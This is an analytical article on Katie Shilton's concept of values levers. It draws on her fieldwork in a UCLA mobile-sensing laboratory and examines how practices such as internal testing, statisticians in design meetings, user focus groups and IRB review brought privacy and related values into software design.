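# Values levers: Katie Shilton's account of how ethics enters technology design

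## What a values lever is and how Shilton found it

A values lever is a design team's practice that opens discussion of social values, such as privacy or fairness, and helps the team agree to treat those values as design criteria, or requirements the product must satisfy. Katie Shilton, a scholar of information ethics and policy, developed the idea as a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), while working in a laboratory that built data-collection software for mobile phones. She set it out in her dissertation, *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies* (2011), and again in a 2013 article, "Values Levers: Building Ethics into Design", in the journal *Science, Technology & Human Values*.

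One of Shilton's cases is a graduate student she calls G. By her account, he had been blasé about privacy and surveillance before he took part in a trial of AndWellness, an app that colleagues were building for health studies. The app collected people's locations and asked about their eating, sleep and exercise. After browsing the questions, G. wrote, "I now understand how critical privacy is for such an application." The laboratory ran trials like this to find bugs, and nobody had planned this one to teach ethics.

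G.'s message illustrates the first half of the definition, since a routine task raised an ethical question for an engineer. It is weaker evidence for the second half, which concerns agreement within a team, because it shows only one student's change of mind.

### The question she inherited

Shilton started from value sensitive design, an approach from Batya Friedman and colleagues that accounts for human values throughout the design process. Its proponents use "value" to mean whatever a person or group considers important in life, though they are mainly concerned with moral values such as justice and human welfare. They ask which values ought to count in a design, which values the people in a given setting hold, and which values a product's features support or hinder. Part of the motive is that regulation often arrives years after a technology does, and in the meantime engineers settle many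 ethical questions, whether or not they mean to.

She also drew on science and technology studies, whose researchers had observed scientists at work in laboratories since the 1970s. Both traditions gave reasons to think that designers' values shape what they build, but neither explained much about why engineers in the middle of a project attend to one value and not another. A common remedy was to put an ethicist on the team. The results were mixed, and the approach was hard to copy because success seemed to depend on personalities and on the goodwill of whoever ran the laboratory.

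Earlier writers had suggested that values help shape the daily work of design. Shilton argued that the routines of design work also shape which values enter a product. She left the moral development of individual engineers out of the study, as a matter for psychologists and educators. Her approach has practical appeal because a laboratory director can do little about an engineer's conscience, but can require everyone to try out their colleagues' software.

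### The laboratory and its projects

The Center for Embedded Networked Sensing (CENS), which the US National Science Foundation funded, had more than 300 affiliated members on five campuses. Its researchers had earlier put sensors into natural environments to measure things like soil moisture. By the time Shilton arrived in 2007, a group of roughly thirty people at UCLA, most of them computer scientists and electrical engineers, had turned to phones.

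The group called its work participatory sensing, which meant collecting data about people and places through phones that volunteers knowingly carry. *Ethical Issues in Participatory Sensing* (Shilton and Estrin 2012) lists proposed uses, including documenting a community's needs and managing chronic illness. Software on an ordinary phone took readings from the camera, microphone, GPS receiver or motion sensor and uploaded them to a CENS server. The server combined the readings with other data, ran its models and sent maps or charts back to the volunteer through a website. Very little stayed on the phone, so the laboratory held the data.

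Three projects took up most of the group's effort while Shilton was there.

The Personal Environmental Impact Report (PEIR) logged a volunteer's location about every thirty seconds. It inferred from these points whether the person was walking, cycling, driving or on a bus, then matched the result to regional air-quality and weather data. The volunteer got an estimate of their carbon footprint and of their exposure to particulate pollution.

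Biketastic was for cyclists in Los Angeles. A rider's phone recorded the route, used its motion sensor to gauge how rough the road was, and sampled sound to measure noise. The routes appeared on a public website, where riders could compare them and add photographs of hazards.

AndWellness, the app G. tried, prompted people with short questions during the day, either at set times or when they reached a certain kind of place, such as a bar. One version tracked cardiovascular risk among young mothers. Another had people at high risk of HIV record their sexual activity and drug use.

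### Four values against surveillance

A system that helps cyclists find quiet roads can also reveal to others where those cyclists have been. In 2008 Shilton watched CENS present its technology to an environmental justice group in East Los Angeles. The teenagers there, from a mostly Latino neighbourhood, rejected it as soon as they understood that the phones would track them. They were sure the police would demand the data.

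Shilton chose to follow four values that counter harms of this kind, and called them anti-surveillance values.

Privacy was the value most familiar to the engineers. In an early test of automatic photography, a volunteer wore a phone around his neck into a locker room, and the designers had to search the database and delete the pictures by hand.

Consent began with the signed form that university research requires. The team also discussed whether one signature is enough when a phone records someone for weeks. A postdoctoral researcher on AndWellness said that people's sense of what needs to be private may change during a study. At CENS, the idea of consent expanded to include participation, meaning that participants have some say over what the phones collect and what happens to the data.

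Equity was about who benefits from the data and who is exposed by it. A graduate student whose project had volunteers photograph rubbish on campus conceded that the project was probably surveillance for the maintenance workers.

Forgetting meant limiting how much data a system collects and how long it keeps that data. The law already allows for forgetting when it clears juvenile records or lets people who go bankrupt start again, and a permanent log of someone's movements would work against that.

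These values competed with students' need for publications and working prototypes. Students called a prototype "functional" if it could collect personal data, and protecting or deleting the data could wait for a later version.

The four values also entered the study in different ways, which affects what Shilton's evidence can show. The laboratory's leaders were worried about privacy before she arrived and hired her because of it. She writes that it took her intervention for the team to articulate equity and forgetting as part of design.

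### How she gathered the evidence

Shilton was an active participant observer. She had a desk in the laboratory, went to its design meetings, co-wrote papers with the engineers and went out for drinks with them. Her field notes run from September 2008 to September 2010 and cover more than 500 hours of contact. Between June 2009 and August 2010 she also interviewed all thirty members of the UCLA group for about an hour each: four faculty members, eight staff, two postdoctoral researchers, eleven graduate students and five undergraduates.

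To these she added 25 publications by members of the group. She left out papers on which she was first author because they were all about values and would have skewed the set. She kept four that she had co-written, reasoning that at CENS the first author decides what a paper is about.

Engineers sometimes found "social values" daunting to discuss, so Shilton began each interview with the person's current projects and discussed ethical issues as they came up.

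### The question that failed

Shilton expected the ethical problems to come from the personal data: what the phones collected, who could see it and what someone might infer from it. So in her first interviews she asked who was in charge of the personal data in each project. The question was obvious to her, but the students gave vague or puzzled answers, and one asked her why it was important.

A postdoctoral researcher helped Shilton see what was wrong. Computer science graduate students make their names by building better systems, with more efficient algorithms and storage, and they gave little thought to the data running through those systems. The laboratory's director made a similar point, telling her that without a system there would be no data at all.

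Shilton changed her wording to ask where the data was stored and who had access to it, which made the question about logistics instead of responsibility. Some people could now answer precisely. One senior graduate student traced his data from the phone, through a switching point, to a database called SensorBase, with the photographs going to Flickr. Others still had no idea. One staff member, working through who could get into a project's database, came up with five possible people, one of whom might have been copied on an email containing the login.

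She concluded that personal data had become infrastructure at CENS, in the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's sense of a background that people depend on and notice mainly when it breaks down. Discussion of values tended to start when something made the team look at the data again, such as a trial like G.'s or a statistician's question about what the numbers meant. This gave Shilton something definite to look for, and the first levers she found were those that drew attention to personal data. Some of the levers she identified later work in other ways.

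### Why "boundary object" did not fit

Shilton first thought of using an existing term, "boundary object", which Star and James Griesemer had introduced in 1989. A boundary object is something that several groups share and interpret differently, but that keeps enough of a common identity to hold their work together. An example is a map that an ecologist and a road planner read for different purposes.

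Personal data at CENS looked like a good candidate for a boundary object, since programmers, statisticians and social scientists all worked with it but understood it differently. But Star had stressed in a 2010 article that boundary objects allow groups to cooperate without consensus. In meetings, Shilton was seeing consensus form, as people who began with different concerns came to accept that a value such as privacy should count in the design. She chose the word "lever" for whatever pushed them to agree.

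The contrast is less clear than it first appears, because later in the dissertation Shilton calls privacy itself a boundary object at CENS. Computer scientists already had classes and conferences on privacy, so everyone could join the discussion, even though they often understood the word differently. The two claims are compatible if privacy was the shared term that let people start talking and the levers were the activities that moved them towards agreement. Still, a team can agree that privacy matters while its members mean different things by it, which would be the kind of cooperation Star described. Changes to the software are better evidence of real agreement than talk in meetings, and Shilton counts such changes among the signs of an effective lever.

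She also uses the term "lever" loosely. In some passages a lever is a practice, in others it is the force that a practice applies, and her list includes advocacy by particular people and winning grants. In *Finding Values Levers*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Shilton (2013) described levers more simply as practices that open conversations and encourage consensus. By then she was applying the idea to social values in general and had a second field site, a project to design a future internet architecture.

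### From field notes to levers

To find levers systematically, Shilton coded her material by tagging passages of the notes, transcripts and papers by topic. She began with a very broad set of tags and gradually sorted them into two families. One covered processes and people in design, such as internal testing, mentorship, funding and contact with users. The other covered values, and marked passages where someone identified an ethical issue, expressed an attitude or acted on one. Where tags from both families overlapped, she looked for a lever, the process or person that had raised the subject of values.

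Looking for overlaps between practices and discussions of values is a sensible way to find candidate levers. It is much less suited to measuring how well they work, because it focuses on the occasions when both occurred. If the team tested an app ten times and privacy came up twice, the search would find those two tests and miss the other eight.

The coding also depended largely on Shilton's own judgement. A fellow graduate student reviewed the coding scheme and coded three of the interviews, and Shilton revised the scheme after they discussed their differences. Shilton alone coded the other 27 interviews and two years of field notes.

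### How much the study can support

The most awkward feature of the study is Shilton's own position in it. An ethics education grant paid her salary, and her job was to raise the values whose appearance she was studying. She admits that it became very difficult to separate the values that originated at CENS from those she had introduced, and compares the problem to a Möbius strip. Her interviewees knew what interested her, and two influential members of the group she was studying sat on her dissertation committee.

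Shilton took several precautions. She treated her own conduct as part of the data and wrote about it critically. She used the interviews to look for concerns that predated her arrival, and she showed her findings to the people she had studied so that they could correct her. That last check can catch factual mistakes, but colleagues and friends are less likely to object to a flattering account of their laboratory.

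Some of the evidence for privacy depends less on Shilton. The director recalled that the group had discussed privacy from the beginning of an early project that involved photographing people's meals. Nine of the 25 publications had a section on privacy, and Shilton co-authored only two of them. All 25 appeared after she joined the group, so she may still have influenced them, but it would be hard to argue that the concern originated with her. The case for equity and forgetting is weaker because she did so much to put them on the agenda.

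Shilton calls CENS, the laboratory she studied, "truly exceptional". Its leaders already cared about anti-surveillance values, its members were used to working across disciplines, and its products gathered obviously personal data. She expects levers to be harder to use elsewhere, and thinks another researcher repeating the work would be unlikely to get the same findings. Without a second laboratory for comparison, she could not tell how much the practices contributed and how much came from leaders who would have pressed for privacy anyway. She suggests studying industrial teams and a team that gives anti-surveillance values little weight, to see whether the levers still work.

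She is mostly careful about causation, writing that her data cannot show that levers cause a team to consider values, and cannot rule out other factors. Yet in the same passage she calls levers necessary, though not sufficient, for anti-surveillance values to enter CENS design. That claim is too strong for a single case, since it implies that the values would have stayed out without the levers, and she had no opportunity to observe CENS without them.

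## The practices that opened ethical discussion, and how each can fail

Shilton judged a lever's effectiveness by whether values became a regular topic in design meetings, whether engineers came to see those values as useful to their work, and whether the product changed. More than once at CENS, a practice achieved only the first of these results.

Her dissertation describes eight levers, one of which is her own work as the team's advocate for values. The other seven include habits that most software teams already have and others that the laboratory's leaders added on purpose.

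### Testing on colleagues

Software teams often try a program on themselves before giving it to anyone else. The director of CENS insisted on this, and in one meeting in 2009 she reminded her students several times to run each other's applications.

A graduate student whom Shilton calls L. was writing software to infer people's activities from GPS readings. She put a map of her own recent movements on a slide for the team. The erratic line showed that she had cut through car parks and petrol stations to get past rush-hour traffic. She took the map down immediately, but her colleagues teased her about her driving for weeks. Another time she ran a colleague's tracking program over a weekend, and on Monday the colleague teased her for not leaving the house. L. later said that some of her interest in privacy came from that experience.

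An engineer testing a location algorithm normally checks whether it has classified the points correctly, but when the points are her own, she also notices what other people can work out from them. L. also thought about who those people might be. She trusted her colleagues with her data, but said she would be scared if a company ran the same project, because she would not know where the data was or how the company used it.

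The effect of seeing one's own data can wear off. A., a staff member who ran the data-collection trials, described "a moment of, Gasp!" when she first showed someone a map that identified her home and workplace. After more tests she relaxed, and told Shilton, "Now it's no big deal." If team members no longer react to their own data, they have most likely grown used to it, and the data may be as revealing as it was before.

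Testing on colleagues also tends to avoid the most sensitive questions. The director gave her location to anyone who wanted it, but said she would not answer questions about her mood honestly if her colleagues could see the answers. She suggested testing AndWellness with a few questions she would not mind answering, about sleep, food and exercise. That was considerate to her staff, but AndWellness's eventual users would have to report drug use and sexual activity, and a test with comfortable questions would not show the engineers what that was like.

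### Statisticians in the design meetings

Statisticians are often involved in a study only at its beginning and end, but at CENS they attended the weekly meetings as members of the team. Their work depends on where measurements come from and what they mean, so they kept bringing the discussion back to data that the programmers took for granted.

In one meeting, a graduate student, T., was planning how to map data that volunteers had collected. A staff member proposed showing only "neutral" facts, such as the time, the place and who the person was with. The lead statistician worried that a week of such data might be so uncertain that people would mistake noise for real patterns. He later told Shilton that T.'s plan for a heat map of rubbish on campus had no baseline, so a bright spot might mean only that more volunteers had walked past.

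In *That's Not An Architecture Problem!*, Shilton (2015) credits debates like this with helping the team agree on legibility, the principle that people should be able to make sense of the data a system collects about them. She traces that principle to concerns about equity. But the conversation she quotes is about statistics, and nobody in it mentions privacy or fairness. A misleading map can harm the people it describes, but a team could correct it for purely methodological reasons, without discussing those people.

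Questions about data can also fail to change a design. In a 2010 meeting about AndWellness, a statistician from public health asked whether other kinds of visualisation would be useful. The director said there was plenty of more interesting work to do, but none of it was needed for the project's tight deadline. The statistician changed the conversation, at least briefly, but the design stayed the same.

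Shilton recommends giving statisticians and social scientists desks in the laboratory and making them full members of the design team. A team that calls them in only to analyse finished data loses most of the benefit, because the engineers have already decided what to collect.

### Privacy as a technical problem

Many of the engineers thought values slowed them down, but the leaders at CENS tried to present privacy as an interesting problem to solve. Shilton first heard this idea from the "area lead", the professor who supervised the participatory sensing projects, after they both attended a National Science Foundation meeting on ethics education. Most people at the meeting seemed to equate ethics with teaching students to follow rules, while some students at CENS were starting to ask how to design for privacy or consent.

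The lead statistician called this approach "a kind of sales pitch" for students not persuaded by appeals to respect. The director admitted she sometimes felt "a little opportunistic" about privacy, because it gave her computer scientists something intellectual to work on. She thought some who began with the technical challenge had come to care about privacy itself.

L. had associated privacy with security protocols, which did not interest her much, and was excited to learn that it could also mean giving people control over their data. She became the lead developer of the Personal Data Vault, a protected store that let volunteers choose which data to share. Work on the vault led to several conference papers and at least one dissertation, so a student could advance her career by working on privacy.

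Treating values as research problems helps less with work that nobody can publish. When Shilton asked why protections for data kept slipping, L. herself said, "it's tedious stuff to do." The PEIR team, for instance, planned to keep raw location data for only six months at a time. It postponed the plan while rushing to get the system running for a national technology exhibition, and never carried it out. Deleting old records is simpler than designing a data vault, but someone has to do it on schedule. A laboratory that treats values only as research problems will probably make progress on privacy but neglect deleting old data.

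### Feedback from users

CENS consulted two groups of users whose reactions to being tracked were very different.

The Biketastic developers asked Los Angeles cycling advocates for advice, and the cyclists wanted live traffic information on their routes. The team could not find a compatible source of traffic data, so it tried to estimate traffic from the noise the phones picked up, and the testers' reviews were mixed. The sessions with the cyclists could be tense, and T., one of the developers, found himself defending each decision they challenged. After this and other trials, he also believed that users were not worried about surveillance. He said "no one cared" because people had chosen to install the app.

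Shilton and Anderson offer a different explanation in *Blended, not Bossy*. The prototypes that the cyclists saw showed the interface, but not how CENS would store the routes or how easily someone could share, steal or sell them. Very few cyclists raised privacy, but they had little reason to think about it. Their silence was poor evidence for T.'s conclusion, but some of the developers used it to argue that they did not need to worry about privacy in the app.

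For AndWellness, the laboratory held focus groups with HIV-positive people at the offices of AIDS Project Los Angeles. In one session that Shilton describes, the leader asked whether participants would report their sexual behaviour for a study. One would answer before sex but not afterwards. Others objected to giving any information about sex but would accept reminders about safety. Participants resisted questions about illegal drugs more strongly, and one knew of someone the police had caught through text messages about methamphetamine. People became more willing to answer when the leader talked about research, payment and password protection. They also cared whether the data would go to a doctor, a therapist or a researcher.

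These conditions gave the designers something specific to build for. M., the postdoctoral researcher who attended, was moved by what she heard. She wrote afterwards that participants wanted the system to capture the context of their answers, since a person who reports feeling suicidal may be expressing momentary stress.

Still, there are reasons to be cautious about the session. The leader kept repeating the questions with new assurances until more people agreed, so it is hard to separate learning their conditions from persuading them. Also, a password would not stop the police from demanding records from the laboratory. Asking users is of little help if the team discounts inconvenient answers. M. thought the participants' suspicion of government monitoring bordered on paranoia, though the teenagers in East Los Angeles had expressed the same fear.

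The difference between the two projects was partly due to funding. AndWellness had funds to pay focus-group participants and the staff who organised the sessions. Biketastic had no outside funding, and its developers had to fit meetings with volunteers around other work.

### Pressure from leaders

The leaders of CENS could choose projects, direct funding and delay a student's degree, but they had different priorities. The director favoured projects with a public benefit, while the co-principal investigator, who often advised her students too, wanted more attention to economically sustainable applications. He told Shilton that "privacy is an illusion", though he would not want his utility company to own the data about his household's water use.

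The leaders' most concrete step was to require a short online form for any project that collected personal data. Designers had to describe the people they would study, the data they wanted and their plans for storing and reusing it. They also had to say whether the project would include measures for privacy or participation, and draft a consent form. According to Shilton and Anderson, nobody could use CENS equipment for a project without completing this check. The director was delighted, but many students came to associate the form with the university's ethics paperwork, partly because the same administrator handled both.

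Students rarely acknowledged their advisers' influence. Only two of Shilton's interviewees did so openly, and most described the leaders as colleagues who gave advice. In a group meeting in 2010, T. said he might collect different data if he had "total liberty", and suggested that the university and the National Science Foundation were limiting his choices. The director, who was his adviser, was incredulous and pointed out that there was "something in between you and NSF", meaning herself. T. replied that she merely passed on the foundation's pressure.

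Shilton did not entirely believe the students' claims of independence, because she had seen advisers change the direction of projects. But even if she is right about the influence, it may not have worked as a lever, which by definition requires discussion and agreement. A student who adds a privacy feature because his adviser controls his funding has complied with a decision, and he may drop the feature once he moves to another laboratory.

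The area lead doubted whether certain technologies were a good idea at all, but he tried to raise these doubts privately because they frustrated the director and halted development. This kept projects moving, but it also kept the most basic ethical question out of the meetings where the team could have discussed it.

### Ethics review by the university

CENS leaders decided early on to submit their projects voluntarily to the university's institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects. The board classed most of them as technical pilots or services, because the researchers were not using the data to draw general conclusions about human behaviour. It exempted most of the few that qualified for review. Only projects that studied things like people's movements or phone use went through the full process.

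The director and the lead statistician valued this process because it made students stop and consider what they were collecting. A., who handled applications to the board, used examples from its training to remind students that researchers who had harmed people must also have thought they were doing the right thing. She told Shilton she could almost see it "click".

Most of the students and design staff Shilton interviewed resented the process. T. thought someone else should handle the applications, since they were not part of designing a system. His more serious complaint was that the board had approved what he considered the most invasive project possible, objecting only that the team was not keeping a form in a locked cabinet. After that he had no respect for the board and saw little point in putting effort into an application.

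A. asked students to attempt the paperwork before she helped them with it, but they left much of the writing to her. As a result, discussion of consent centered on an administrator's forms and took place outside the meetings where engineers made decisions about the software. Paperwork that designers can hand to someone else is unlikely to change the design.

Shilton attributes the board's weakness almost entirely to its position outside the team. T.'s story suggests that its lack of expertise mattered at least as much. He objected to a review that had missed the risks in his own system, and he might have listened to an outside board that understood them. Shilton does recommend that review boards include engineers and statisticians who can judge large collections of personal data.

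### Funding and team size

Funding is more a condition that makes other practices possible than a practice itself. At CENS it paid for staff and focus groups, and it also affected how teams talked. AndWellness had money and a large team, so it needed formal weekly planning meetings, where people raised concerns about values. Two smaller projects, Biketastic and WhatsInvasive, each had two or three developers and little or no initial funding. Their teams met informally, often at short notice, did much of their work by email, and raised fewer ethical concerns.

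The comparison cannot isolate the effect of money. AndWellness also collected far more sensitive information, and both the laboratory's leaders and Shilton often attended its meetings. Any of these differences could have produced more discussion of privacy. A small team with an engaged leader and obviously sensitive data would be a useful comparison, but Shilton does not describe one.

A grant does not guarantee time for values either. The area lead said that funding largely determined which projects CENS took on, and that he could not find enough resources for its work with a Filipino workers' centre. Lack of outside funding ended both PEIR and Biketastic. If a grant pays for a prototype and a demonstration but not for staff to manage the data afterwards, a larger budget may just produce a system that collects more data.

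### Which practices worked best

Shilton names internal testing and interdisciplinary work among the most successful levers, and considers her own advocacy effective. She describes user feedback as influential but sometimes inconsistent. IRB review is the only lever whose effects she calls ambivalent, and she singles it out as needing refinement. She based these judgements on observation, and did not score the practices or count the design changes that followed each one.

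She also divides the levers by origin. *Inherent* levers were already part of the laboratory's work, while *introduced* levers were deliberate additions.

| Practice | Origin, in Shilton's classification | Sign of trouble at CENS |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Inherent | Testers get used to seeing their own data |
| Interdisciplinary teams | Inherent | Questions about data do not affect the design |
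| Designing around constraints | Inherent | Routine tasks such as deletion never get done |
| Funding | Inherent | Money runs out, or small teams skip formal planning |
| User feedback | Introduced | Developers take silence as a lack of concern |
| Leader advocacy | Introduced | Students comply without discussing the reasons |
| Institutional mandates | Introduced | Designers leave the forms to an administrator |

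Shilton thinks inherent levers are especially valuable because the ethical concern comes from the designers themselves. Nobody can dismiss L.'s embarrassment over her map as the complaint of an outsider who does not understand the technology. But the line between inherent levers and others is blurry. Internal testing counts as inherent, yet it was sometimes unpopular with students, and the director had to keep enforcing it. This suggests that a leader can make a lever routine by insisting on it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy the practice.

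Shilton concludes more broadly that the levers with the most impact all operated inside the design environment. The evidence for this is thin, because the IRB is her only example of a lever that stayed outside and did poorly. She also describes users as outsiders, yet the HIV focus groups gave the designers a clearer idea of what privacy required.

In later work, Shilton defined levers more narrowly. In her 2013 talk, she said that leaders and advocates can "enable and strengthen" levers, which implies they are not levers. She has since described the levers of her 2013 article as work practices "distinct from interventions". Shilton and Anderson still include navigating institutional mandates among their examples, alongside interdisciplinary work and working with users. The narrower definition makes it easier to tell a lever from the person who sets it up. For example, when the director told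 her students to run each other's software, she set up a lever, which was the testing itself.

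## Turning an agreed value into a feature, and who should do it

A team that agrees privacy is important still has to decide what its software should do differently. Shilton divides this work at CENS into three steps. The team first identifies a value and makes the case for it. It then translates the value into design principles, which are rules such as collecting only the data a project needs. Finally, it turns the principles into features, such as a screen for choosing who sees the data or a routine for deleting it.

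The first step was fairly easy with the leaders of CENS, most of whom already cared about privacy and social justice, but students varied more. The area lead pressed for the second step because projects and technology kept changing, and he thought a team with principles could reason from them each time instead of starting from nothing.

He also said that by the time a team was designing something, it was no longer questioning the project's original purpose. The decisions to avoid surveillance and military work came earlier and were often unspoken. The three steps can therefore help a team make a tracking app more private, but they come too late to help it decide whether to build the app.

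### What privacy came to mean at CENS

Privacy was the first value the team tried to turn into a feature, and the one it worked on most thoroughly. Shilton developed the definition with the director, the area lead, the lead statistician and a UCLA law professor. An early version appears in *Achieving Participatory Privacy Regulation* (Shilton, Burke and colleagues, 2008), a technical report for the laboratory's designers. The report describes privacy as a process in which people selectively control access to themselves or to information about themselves. Its example is a whispered conversation in a crowded café, which can feel private because the speakers know of no way for their words to travel further. Someone whose phone keeps uploading its location has much less idea where the information will go.

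The team called its approach "participatory privacy regulation". People reveal different things as parents, bosses or friends, and may change their minds later, so a single on/off switch cannot express what they want. The team wanted participants to be involved in the privacy decisions that come up when a phone records something, when a researcher chooses how detailed a map should be, and when someone decides how long to keep the records.

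The 2008 report contained five guidelines, which the team revised over several papers. Shilton, Burke and colleagues (2009), in *Designing the Personal Data Stream*, presented a later version along with a plan for protected storage. The final list in Shilton's dissertation has four principles:

- Participant control: people own their raw data, can give or withdraw permission to use parts of it, and have a say in how researchers collect, process and discard it.
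- Long-term engagement: people can keep making decisions about their data until someone deletes it, because their circumstances may change.
- Legibility: the system helps people understand their data with tools such as maps and charts, and shows them who has looked at it, where it has gone and how long it will stay there.
- Parsimony: researchers collect the data their question requires and as little else as possible.

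The first three principles depend on participants doing some work, such as studying a map or revisiting an old decision. They do little to protect people who are busy or never open the settings. Parsimony protects those people too, but it requires researchers to give up data they might want.

Shilton's distinction between values and principles also changed. In *Technology Development with an Agenda*, Shilton (2010) listed local control, participation, legibility and parsimony as values. In her dissertation a year later, she treated much the same four ideas as principles that served privacy, consent, equity and forgetting. The first two steps were evidently less distinct in practice than they look in the three-step scheme.

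### The chart that nobody used

Shilton made her first attempt at the last step largely by herself. The 2008 report has four co-authors, but she describes its chart of privacy features as her own effort. The chart followed personal data through seven stages, from capture to reuse. For each stage, it listed a decision that a participant might make, the action that would express it, and what the software would have to allow. At the retention stage, for example, a participant who wanted her data deleted at the end of a project would set a time limit, and the system would delete the data automatically when it passed.

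As far as Shilton knows, nobody referred to the chart during design. She wonders whether it was too linear or wordy, or whether she failed to promote it. She also says she lacked the language and the understanding of CENS design to affect technical decisions. This last explanation is the most convincing, because the chart's ideas were reasonable. Its recommendations included selective sharing and control over the level of detail, and both came up again when engineers worked on the Personal Data Vault. But the chart did not specify how to build these features or which part of an existing system to change.

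### Building the Personal Data Vault

The people working on privacy thought it was backwards for an app's developers to hold everyone's records. They designed the vault as online storage that would receive the data first, so an app would get only the parts the participant chose to share.

Shilton could help define the vault's purpose, but she needed engineers to build it. L. wrote her computer science dissertation on filters that would let people match their sharing rules to their daily lives. The leaders suggested that the vault could negotiate with outside apps to share less detailed data, or send them false locations for hours that someone wanted to keep private. *Personal data vaults* (Mun, Hao and colleagues, 2010) presented the system at a computer networking conference, and Shilton was one of its eight authors.

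Much of the translation took place in conversations about what existing tools could do. On a call with teams building similar vaults, a Stanford researcher asked whether access to the data would depend on identity. A Rutgers researcher replied that, for privacy, it should depend on purpose. The group discussed managing identity with the existing OpenID standard and set aside the question of tracking purpose. A vault that can check only identity cannot detect when a researcher with permission to study someone's diet uses the same records for something else.

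The team had a similar discussion with a laboratory at MIT that was developing a language for writing sharing rules. The area lead asked whether the language could reduce the level of detail, add noise or send fake data. The MIT researchers said it could not do so directly, and that CENS would have to supply the fake data and specify when to use it. The CENS team learned from this which parts of the job it would have to do itself.

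The vault got much further than the chart, which supports Shilton's view that translation has to involve engineers. But the vault also offered students publications and a dissertation topic, so collaboration may not have been the only reason for its success.

Software also cannot protect a vault from every threat. A vault holds records from several apps in one place, where a court could demand them. In *Self Surveillance Privacy*, Kang and Shilton (2013) proposed a new profession of data guardians, who would manage people's vaults under a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest. They also recommended an evidentiary privilege, similar to the one for trade secrets, to protect data held by a licensed guardian.

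### A worked example: the inference tool

The team wanted the vault to include an inference tool that would show people what others could work out from the data they shared. While developing it, L. emailed Shilton to say that she and her colleagues were confused about what it should do. It was supposed to improve legibility, and they wanted it to be more than another way of displaying data. L. had gone back to Shilton's paper on the principles, which called for tools that could analyse all of a user's sharing decisions together. L. understood this but could not think of a good situation for using one.

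Shilton replied with the example of a woman who uses PEIR and AndWellness, both through a vault. She shares her commuting routes with PEIR, but only between nine and five. She also shares her location with AndWellness when she answers its survey questions, but not her routes. A basic display would show her the routes PEIR receives and the locations AndWellness receives, and she might not worry about either.

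But she may also answer survey questions in the evening or at the weekend. If the two projects combined their data, they could infer trips outside her commute. The inference tool would warn her, and she might decide to share her survey locations only between nine and five as well. Both apps came from CENS, so someone could realistically combine the data. Shilton suggested that a more complicated version could include a Facebook post about dinner at a named restaurant.

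L. liked the example and proposed that they think of more and look for ways to generalise them. Unlike the chart, the email specified the data, a warning to produce from it, and a choice that the warning might change. The hardest technical work was still ahead, because a programmer can write a check for one risky combination, but the possible combinations multiply with every app a person adds.

A shortage of skills also held back legibility. The director called the laboratory's interface and visualisation work "completely arbitrary and unaddressed", and the lead statistician wanted more people who knew about usability.

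### Protections left for the next version

When Shilton asked developers in interviews whether they were concerned about privacy and the other values, they often said yes but had more trouble explaining what they had done about it. One graduate student said the team had planned to use the vault, but "it vanished basically", and the phones now connected directly to the database. A staff member said full authentication and security would come in the second prototype, because there had been no time to set them up for the first.

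They appear to have been talking about AndWellness. Assurances that included password protection had made people in the HIV focus groups more willing to answer its questions about drugs and sex. The students had agreed that privacy was important, and colleagues in the same laboratory were building a tool to protect it, but the prototype went ahead without it.

Shilton nevertheless lists the vault, along with data filtering and retention limits, among the features that went into multiple CENS projects. She does not say there which projects used which features, and the graduate student's answer suggests that at least one planned use of the vault did not happen. In a smaller but more specific example, software for monitoring battery use included measures to make its data anonymous.

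### The values advocate

Shilton's job at CENS was to keep these questions on the agenda, a role she calls "values advocate". In large meetings she brought up privacy, consent, equity and forgetting. With individual students, she asked how data would move through the planned system. Together they considered what someone could infer from the data, then looked for a technical solution. She worked this way with T., for example, on altering Biketastic's data to protect riders' privacy. The area lead said that her role had formalised this questioning, and that silence could otherwise amount to permission.

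In 2010 Shilton described becoming a full member of the team as the first sign that an advocate's intervention has succeeded. She drafted privacy policies for PEIR within a month or two of arriving, helped organise focus groups and found grants for ethics projects. She thinks being in the laboratory day after day mattered more than staying for years.

Joining the team so fully also made it harder for her to keep to her principles. She once surprised herself by suggesting that AndWellness track people's locations continuously, instead of recording only where they answered questions. This went against parsimony, though it would have made a valuable new result possible. She thought the lapse helped in one way, by showing the engineers that she was not rigid. But a team hires an advocate partly to resist the appeal of extra data, which she was now proposing to collect. Shilton recommends that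 advocates have supervisors outside the laboratory, keep in touch with others who share their concerns and perhaps work for fixed terms.

The engineers also handed some of their ethical responsibility to her. M., the postdoctoral researcher, said it was a relief to have an expert, partly because "we don't have to think about it". L. said the social scientist defined what the system should support, so "I just need to build the system". L. added, laughing, that people could not really complain about a requirement if it came from a social scientist.

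Shilton acknowledges that her presence increased discussion of values but also moved responsibility for some decisions away from the engineers. Students had shifted responsibility to the university's review board in much the same way, through their ethics paperwork. But Shilton, unlike the board, took part in design meetings, and L. still had to think a lot about privacy to build the filters. A stronger test would be whether the engineers kept raising questions about values without her, but her field notes end while she was still working there.

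### Whose values should count

Shilton told a technical collaborator that being the person who only informs a project sometimes felt bossy. The collaborator suggested "blended, not bossy", and the phrase became the title of a 2017 article by Shilton and Anderson. In it, they compare four ways of assigning responsibility for ethics in design: to users, to advocates, to the team's everyday practices, or to engineers with unusual ethical skill.

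Users can take responsibility through participatory design, in which they join the project and speak for their own values. Critics of value sensitive design have argued for giving users more authority. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected in 2009 that its methods favoured values researchers already knew, because a ready-made list makes it harder to discover others. They wanted researchers to treat the people they study as the experts. Borning, who had co-written an account of value sensitive design with Friedman, argued with Muller in 2012 that some writing on the approach claimed too much authority for the researcher, and that the field should stop presenting values as universal.

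Their objection applies to Shilton's work at CENS too. She and the leaders chose the values and wrote the principles, which mostly assume that people will accept data collection if they can control it. The four principles offer little to people who reject the tracking altogether, as the teenagers in East Los Angeles did.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins defended the need for expertise in a 2013 paper. They warned that a team relying only on users may commit the naturalistic fallacy of concluding that people ought to value whatever they already value. The public long ignored sustainability, for instance, until environmental ethicists broadened the debate. They wanted an ethicist on the team to find values that the people involved had overlooked, and they doubted that engineers could do this without training. The cyclists didn't mention privacy, which gives this view some support, though a prototype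 that showed where the routes went might have helped as much as an ethicist.

Shilton and Anderson illustrate what advocates can contribute with an example from PHeNoM, a project to develop medical blood tests for home use. Researchers interested in trust asked the engineers how a chart's scale would affect people reading their vitamin levels, since the scale can make a departure from normal look smaller or larger. But advocates tend to bring their own list of values, often with a Western bias, and a team may use having an advocate as a reason to leave users out. Advocates also need a lot of time. On the projects where Shilton worked mostly at a distance, building enough trust took years.

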